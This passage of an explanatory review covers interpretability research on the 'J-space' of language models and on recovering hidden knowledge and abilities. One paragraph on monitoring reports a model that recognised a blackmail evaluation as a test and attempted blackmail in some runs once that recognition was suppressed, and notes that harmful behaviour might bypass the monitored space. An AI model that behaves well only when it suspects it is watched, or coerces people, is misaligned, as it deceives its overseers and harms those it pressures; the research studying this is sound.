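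The tuned lens has the opposite bias because it is trained to predict the model's final output from every layer. On a question that required identifying Mars and then giving its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from early on. The Jacobian lens is worse than the other two at predicting the next token. But on two-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate concept from the model's activations changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions for that concept.

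### The J-space and its capacity

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has entries, so combinations of J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any activation. Being such a combination is informative only if the combination is short. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of sums of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients:

$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{ \sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w \;:\; |S| \le k,\; c_w \ge 0 \Big\}.$$

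$k$ is usually 25 or less. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, approximated by a search that selects a few vectors at a time. The rest of the activation is the non-J-space component.

The figure of 25 is about how many vectors can be added at a typical position in the middle layers before the next one improves the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. Together, these vectors explain at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explain, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

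The study numbers layers by depth from 0 to 100. Readings are mostly noise before about layer 38, and after about layer 92 they become predictions of the next token. Between those layers, the top word often stays the same across neighbouring tokens, which suggests content that persists for more than one token.

Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and counted how many of the words ranked among the top 25 lens readings at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read appeared across the middle layers combined, but only one or two appeared at any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model seems to represent the category through many of its members. When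 the category changed, the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

### Report and silent reasoning

To test whether reports depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. They then exchanged the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and left everything else alone. With $V = [v_s \; v_t]$ holding the two vectors, $V^\dagger$ its pseudoinverse and $\sigma$ swapping two numbers, the edit is

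$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

The model answered "Rugby". The method partly guarantees this success, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output words. Silent reasoning is a stronger test. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with the small model Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

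Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%, so the model uses the animal ("ant") before it has the number ("6"). If the first swap worked only because the vector for "ant" contained some "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

These swaps don't show that the J-space is special, since other directions for the same concept might work equally well. The researchers therefore built concept vectors from average activations instead of the lens, and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for 6% to 7% of the vector's variance in the naming task and 10% to 15% in two-step questions.

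| What they swapped | Naming task: new item in top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The small component has most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder acts mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. That inference is less secure for the two-step questions, because holding the coordinates fixed also keeps "spider" present in its most influential form. Part of the drop from 28% to 6% could therefore come from competition between "spider" and "ant".

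Some steps of silent reasoning take place outside the J-space. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order, and swapping the 21 inside Sonnet 4.5 for 63 made the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model appears to do the first addition outside the J-space and put only the result in it.

### Holding a concept on instruction

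To test whether the model could keep something in mind while doing something else, as people can, the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence as usual in both cases.

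The effect tended to grow with model size across Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and was almost absent when the prompt didn't contain the concept or the sum. But mentioning either one, with no instruction to think about it, put the target in the J-space on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate raised that rate only modestly, so much of the effect is priming. The scoring was also generous, since a trial counted as a success if the target ranked first at any layer and any position.

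Evidence of control comes from the attempts to reduce a concept's presence. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant lowered the rate well below the rate for a bare mention, though not to zero. The rate stayed about the same as for a bare mention when the model was told not to think about the concept.

Instructions seem to act mainly on the J-space. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "python" rose in the lens, but a probe for Python code hardly changed once its J-space component was removed. Across four such properties, the instruction shifted these probes by at most about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property shifted them by three to six.

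### One vector for several questions

If the J-space is a shared format, a single edit should change the answers to many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this with four questions in each of four categories, for a total of 192 swaps. The intended answer was the model's top answer in 76 swaps, or 40%, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

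Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, and none of the 48 between number words did. Swaps worked most often when the original concept was strongly present in the lens. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for the number words. Reuse across questions is therefore well supported for countries but much less so for the other categories.

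The model's weights provide some independent evidence for this separation. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it didn't do this for the output directions of single neurons. A small set of attention heads also copies J-lens vectors between positions. In one experiment, the researchers added the vector for a word such as "lightning" while the model read a question about whether it noticed an injected thought. Switching off the copying heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off other heads from the same layers didn't reduce it.

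### Tasks that bypass the J-space

The proposal also predicts that routine processing should not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model eight passages, one of them in Spanish, and swapped each passage's language for another in the J-space over the tokens of the question that followed. With Spanish swapped for French, the model answered "French" when asked to name the language. When asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it.

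"Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all these tasks, so a word can be readable there even when the model doesn't use it for the task. The continuation result is weaker than it looks because the swap covered only the question. Attention can still reach the passage, where every word is a further cue to its language.

The experiment with line lengths avoids this problem. The model was given 11 passages and had to continue the text with line breaks in the right places, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number. While it continued the text, almost no numbers appeared in the lens, yet the breaks came at about the right column. When it had to state the length, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one example. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties at every position changed the answer from 46 to 65 and the first letter from F to S. The swap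 did not change the line breaks, as expected, since the J-space held almost nothing to swap during that task. The evidence for automatic processing is therefore that the model placed the breaks correctly while numbers were almost absent from the lens.

So the model can use a quantity at a given step without being able to report it, and a question can put the quantity into a form the model can report. Similarly, Anna's anger might influence the next adjective in her story even though "angry" doesn't appear in the lens. An investigator who read only the lens would then wrongly conclude that the anger was inactive.

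### Suppressing the whole J-space

To see which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks while removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token position, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept the vectors for the ten most likely output tokens to avoid simply deleting the answer.

Five tasks were nearly unaffected even by the widest removal: multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Seven others fell well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5:

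- two-step factual questions, which dropped to near zero
- trivia questions
- analogies
- summaries
- translation
- decoding a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet
- writing sonnets.

Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps store what the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

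The study distinguishes automatic from flexible processing, but the results also fit a simpler distinction between choosing an answer and producing one. Trivia questions, like many multiple-choice questions, mostly need a single fact, but only the trivia scores collapsed. To answer an open question, the model must generate particular words, and removing directions tied to words may interfere with that even when the directions for the most likely next tokens are kept. The study also suggests that "automatic" processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, and the empirical finding would be which tasks do so.

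### What the lens can miss

The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" only as separate words. In a version of the blackmail test that Sofroniew and colleagues used, it showed "black" but had no vector for "blackmail". A variant called the template lens builds a vector for a longer word from the average activation just before the word would appear. It worked about equally well for concepts of up to four tokens, but sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Neither version shows how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear as a plain list.

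Readings from the first third of the network are noisy, perhaps because the early layers hold nothing that the model could report, or perhaps because they hold reportable content in a form that an average derivative fails to translate. The researchers also can't make sense of some readings from the middle layers.

Averaging a derivative over many texts can hide effects that cancel out. If a direction raises the score of "yes" in half of the texts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, however important it is in each text. Derivatives also describe only small changes, so they can miss an effect that starts at a threshold. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using a concept.

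This separation matters for monitoring. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. Removing the vectors for "fake", "fictional" and similar words cut that to 3%, and the model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. So the J-space held something that affected the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that it holds every plan, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it, as line breaking does.

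Most of the numbers come from Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public. The team released its code, and a public demonstration runs the lens on open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether much smaller models have a weaker J-space or none.

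### Objections from neuroscience

Anthropic invited Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, to comment on the finding. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) calls it a landmark but lists several differences from the human workspace. Dehaene and Naccache corresponded with the team while the study was still changing, and some of the study's experiments respond to their objections.

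One objection concerns ignition. In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to enter the workspace fully or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache asked for a test with graded input. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors,

$$(1-\alpha)\, e_B + \alpha\, e_A ,$$

and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. In early layers the activation followed the blend smoothly. From about layer 38 it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This resembles ignition, but the non-J-space component also came to switch abruptly, only somewhat later and less sharply. The experiment therefore shows that the network settles on one reading of its input at about the depth where the J-space begins. It doesn't show that entry into the J-space causes this.

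Dehaene and Naccache also considered 25 active concepts too many, since human working memory is usually estimated to hold three or four. The word-list experiments largely resolve this objection by reducing the number to a few unrelated ideas. If capacity is limited, two tasks should also interfere with each other. When the model had to hold two concepts while copying a sentence, they appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. A concept and a sum rarely appeared together. Where one was present, the other was also present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. With the concept added, the sum's answer appeared at any token 72% of the time, down from 95%. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of limited capacity but consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

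Their other objections concern architecture. Their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else. They regard this difference as largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious. They give more weight to recurrence, the loops that sustain activity in the brain, because a transformer's forward pass has none. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a stack of layers can substitute for a loop for as many steps as there are layers, and that a model can continue for longer by writing text and reading it back. They also point out that attention can retrieve earlier activations intact, so the J-space has less need to sustain activity than a human workspace, which has no such store.

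### Reports of experience

Whether these functions amount to consciousness depends on the theory one accepts. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is just having it enter the global workspace. Other theories require more, such as a particular biological substrate, and experiments on what a network computes can't show which theory is correct.

When asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 normally used sensory and emotional language. After researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors between layers 38 and 54, the answers stayed fluent but became detached and mechanical, while other changes of the same size had little effect. The same happened when the models described how someone else might feel on opening an unexpected letter. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general. Anthropic's *A global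 workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, accordingly states that the results don't show whether Claude is conscious as people are or feels anything at all.

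## Recovering knowledge and abilities that ordinary inputs do not activate

Suppose a story describes Anna as angry, but the model answers "calm" when asked how she feels. The activations may still contain "angry", perhaps outside the J-space, where it doesn't affect the answer. Or the model may not compute her mood on this input, although it would if the question were reworded or the model were trained a little more. In both cases, the output alone suggests that the model can't identify her mood. To tell the cases apart, an investigator has to examine the activations before changing the input or the model.

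### A probe and a spoken answer from the same pass

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave a model 80 yes-or-no questions from CLADDER, a test of causal reasoning. These questions describe worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. At the last token of each prompt, they applied a linear probe and recorded whether the model preferred "Yes" or "No", both in the same forward pass. They had trained the probe only on questions that agree with common sense.

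In all eight models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe gave the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time, and larger models did no better.

The probe's score may be inflated because, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge, the label was partly confounded with the format of the question. They paired each question with one that swapped cause and effect, so a probe might score well by detecting the order in which the two appeared. The smallest model's score of 96.9% is consistent with this. They therefore rely on a more controlled set of questions, which distinguishes "a causes b" from "a and b share a cause" and from mere correlation. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's own answers were both right on all of these questions, so the results support the probe but don't reproduce the gap between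 the two.

Ding and Zhang next tested whether the model uses the direction. For 30 pairs of commonsense questions, they measured how much Qwen2.5-7B's next-token predictions differed between a question and its reversed partner. Removing the direction at layer 27 shrank this difference by 96%. Removing a direction fitted to nonsense questions shrank it by 32%, and removing a random direction had almost no effect. So the direction affects the output on ordinary questions. But changing only the activation's value along the direction moved accuracy on questions that contradict common sense by at most 2.5 points, which was too little to detect with so few questions.

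Copying the whole layer-27 vector from a matching commonsense question corrected 24 of Qwen2.5-7B's 42 wrong answers. The model has only 28 layers, so the copied vector may already have contained the other question's finished answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that copying the vector made the model output answers it already contained.

Changing the answer format had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% on the ordinary question, "Did c cause e?", and 98.8% when it chose between "c → e" and "e → c" as options A and B. The model can clearly infer the correct causal direction from the prompt. But the new format may have triggered a different computation, so the result doesn't show that the model also inferred the direction when answering yes or no.

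A probe also has an unfair advantage over the model's own answers if the prompt doesn't explain the labels. *Structured but Silent* reduced this problem by giving models the definitions and four labelled examples before asking them to classify 920 requests. Its probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 94% of the same requests, before the model wrote anything.

### Ranking answers that the model never gives

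A single wrong answer is a poor measure of factual knowledge, because the model might have given a right one on the next attempt. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. If $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$ to question $q$, and $S$ is some way of scoring answers, the degree of knowledge is

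$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\,[\,S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\,].$$

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked to check it. An internal score can use the model's activations. Knowledge is "hidden" when an internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

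One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. The scores for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
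| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The study covered about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. On average, it measured 40% more knowledge than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

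Asking the model to check an answer gave the best external score in every setting. Some knowledge that looks hidden when the model generates an answer can therefore be recovered by asking it to check the correct answer. Unlike the external scores, the probe was trained on labelled examples, which could explain part of the remaining gap.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. A random ranking of ten candidates would put the correct answer first 10% of the time, so this result is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge where the samples contained many different wrong answers. The model's failure to generate these answers also limits accuracy in practice. Choosing the probe's top-ranked answer from the samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0%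 if the samples had always included the correct answer.

The probe reads the activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer together. The model may therefore compute the link between the B58 and Volvo Buses only once both names are in the input, and these results don't show that "Volvo Buses" was in the activations when the model had read only the question. Hidden knowledge in this sense could belong to either of the two cases.

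### Facts that depend on the context

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without access to the models' activations. A model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the missing name after reading the original passage up to where the name appears, or answer a question placed at the end of that passage. It "knows" the fact if it can answer four questions without the passage. Two questions follow the order of the original text, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

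The best models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without writing out their reasoning first. When allowed to reason, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The definitions account for some of this difference. Encoding requires success on either of two tasks, while knowledge requires success on all four questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts and know only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$, even if the passage gave no help. But the real failures were concentrated among obscure facts and reverse questions rather than spread randomly, and in multiple-choice tests the models recognised answers to reverse questions as easily as answers to direct ones. This supports Calderon and colleagues' view that the weights store many facts that the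 models can recall only in a suitable context. They suggest that the hidden knowledge in the earlier study may be of this kind.

### An ability that appears before prompts can reach it

A model can also have an ability during training before ordinary prompts elicit it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained a model on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones. The training data contained no such pictures, so the model had to combine colour and size in a new way.

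With ordinary prompts, some training runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others never did. Two other methods, tested on saved versions of the model, worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. One added the direction for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the prompt. The other exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

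Neither method worked much earlier than that. The earlier versions therefore serve as comparison models that lack the ability. They received the same strong push towards blue and failed to produce small blue circles, so the push alone is not enough to produce them.

Park and colleagues also took the part that processes the prompt from a finished model and inserted it into versions from earlier in training. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same training step as the two interventions. This suggests that the model could already draw the picture by that step and later learned to connect the prompt to that ability.

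A model trained on photographs of faces, none of them showing women with hats, failed to produce such images from ordinary prompts throughout two million steps of training, but it did produce them when its activations were altered. Most of the evidence still comes from tiny synthetic images with two or three properties, and Park and colleagues hypothesize that the result extends to generative models in general. The language-model results described here come mainly from fully trained models, so they don't test whether abilities appear in the same order during training.

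### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A method that brings out an ability might have supplied it rather than revealed it. Three kinds of evidence help to tell which happened: how little the method needs to work, whether it succeeds on cases it did not cover, and whether it fails on a comparison model that lacks the ability.

| Method | What the investigator adds | Result that favours revealing over teaching |
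|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Different words or more context | The new wording works on many questions, and a comparison model still fails with it |
| Examples in the prompt | Sample questions with answers | One or two examples are enough, they help with unrelated cases, and a comparison model gains little from them |
| Steering | A vector added to the activations | A vector from a few cases works on others, while random vectors and a vector fitted to the comparison model in the same way do not |
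| Light fine-tuning | Small changes to the weights | A few examples improve untrained cases, and the same training barely helps a comparison model |

Rephrasing adds the least information, but new wording can narrow the possible answers or contain a clue. The question about cause and effect allows only two answers, and a Wikipedia passage might make the missing name easier to guess. Calderon and colleagues chose names that they judged hard to guess from the passage.

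Examples in the prompt leave the weights unchanged, but a model can still learn from them. Many language models, like most people, can learn a simple code from three examples. Testing on new messages in the same code doesn't rule this out, since a model that had just learned the rule would also pass. The comparison model matters most in such cases.

Steering can replace worked examples in a prompt. *ELICIT* (2024) took vectors from runs with such examples and added them to runs without any. Across 20 tasks, this improved results over plain prompting by an average of 11.4% without lengthening the prompt, and in some cases matched prompts with 16 examples. The vector may carry information from the examples, so the investigator should test it on a task the examples don't cover. If steering works through a pathway that no ordinary input uses, it shows what the weights can do, but not what the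 model would do on a natural prompt.

### Measuring what fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is the method most likely to teach. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much the model learns from its training examples. Before training on each example, they record how surprising the correct answer is to the model, in bits. They add these values up and subtract what $n$ new answers would cost the finished model:

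$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) .$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights before example $i$, $\theta^*$ are the final weights, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average surprise on test questions.

Suppose two models each train on 20 yes-or-no questions, and their surprise falls from 1 bit per answer to 0.1. The first model improves fully after one example, so its surprise totals $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ bits. Subtracting the $20 \times 0.1 = 2$ bits that the trained model would total on 20 questions leaves 0.9 bits. The second model improves steadily over the 20 examples and totals 11 bits, which leaves 9. Both end up equally good, but the second had to take in ten times as much information.

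One example might be enough to bring out an ability that a model already has. A model given "What is 2 + 2?" could reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If it can already produce all three kinds of reply, the example only has to show which kind the investigator wants. Learning to add would take many more examples. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits, often from one example, can unlock a large part of a language model's best performance, while teaching an ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more bits.

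Donoway and colleagues also report that the information gained per example falls steadily as the number of examples grows when training reveals an existing ability, but may rise first when training teaches a new one, because the model can't generalise until it has seen enough parts of the task. Learning the answer format can disturb this pattern early on, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. They also preview experiments in which first teaching a related skill, such as multiplication, reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. The measure therefore depends on what the model could do beforehand, and a low value may reflect a closely related skill rather than the ability itself. The measure also depends on the training algorithm, so a comparison between two models has to use the same algorithm for both.

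Another way to limit how much new information fine-tuning can teach a model is to train only a few parameters. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, which is too little for a large table of new facts. It may be enough for an instruction such as "give only the final number", so part of the recovered improvement could come from learning the answer format.

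*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such text. The large model also improved when very few parameters were trained, so having more weights to train doesn't explain its gain. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the small models may learn less from any 29 examples.

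Researchers sometimes also use repeated sampling to test whether fine-tuning adds new capabilities or only makes existing solutions more likely. If it only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should catch up once both models have enough attempts at each problem. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) found that its fine-tuned model stayed ahead even after very many attempts, and concluded that the model had gained new capabilities. But a solution that never appears in the samples may only be rare, like a unit that never fires in a sample. For example, "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it first.

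### Twenty examples and two models

In a hypothetical test on the birthplaces of minor composers, each question has ten options, and a model scores 10%, the same as guessing. After an investigator fine-tunes it on 20 of these questions, it scores 80% on 500 questions about other composers. A comparison model with the same design, but with no biographies of composers in its training text, goes from 10% to 15% after the same fine-tuning.

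The 20 training examples can't have supplied the test answers. Choosing one option in ten takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, so the training answers hold at most 66 bits, while the test answers hold about 1,660. A shortcut, such as choosing the largest city on the list as the birthplace, is also unlikely to be the main explanation, because the comparison model could have learned it too and gained only 5 points. A shortcut may explain those 5 points, and probably a similar part of the tested model's gain. Most of the other 65 points must depend on something the tested model had before the fine-tuning.

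Success after fine-tuning doesn't show that the original model was already working out the birthplaces without expressing them. Testing that requires training a probe on the original model's activations at the end of each question, with the usual controls. If the probe can identify the right option, the information was present but unexpressed. If it fails, the model may have computed the answer only after fine-tuning, although a failed probe is weak evidence that the information was absent.

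The missing biographies may not explain the whole difference between the models, because the comparison model might also be worse at learning from small datasets. The investigator can check this by training both models on a task that is new to them, such as a made-up code. If they learn it equally fast, the biographies become the more likely explanation.

The same figures would be weaker evidence that a model already knew how to solve a type of equation. Twenty examples can reveal a rule that solves 500 other equations, though they can't reveal the birthplaces of 500 other composers. A model that had learned most of the necessary algebra might pick up the last step from the examples, while a model with no algebra would not. The jump to 80% would then show that the tested model was ready to learn the rule, but not that it already knew the rule.

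If the comparison model had also reached 80%, the tested model's score would be poor evidence of earlier knowledge, and the investigator would have to look for a shortcut or for biographies left in the comparison model's training text. The tested model may also have stored answers to some of the 20% of questions it still gets wrong, and a different prompt or another 20 examples might recover them.
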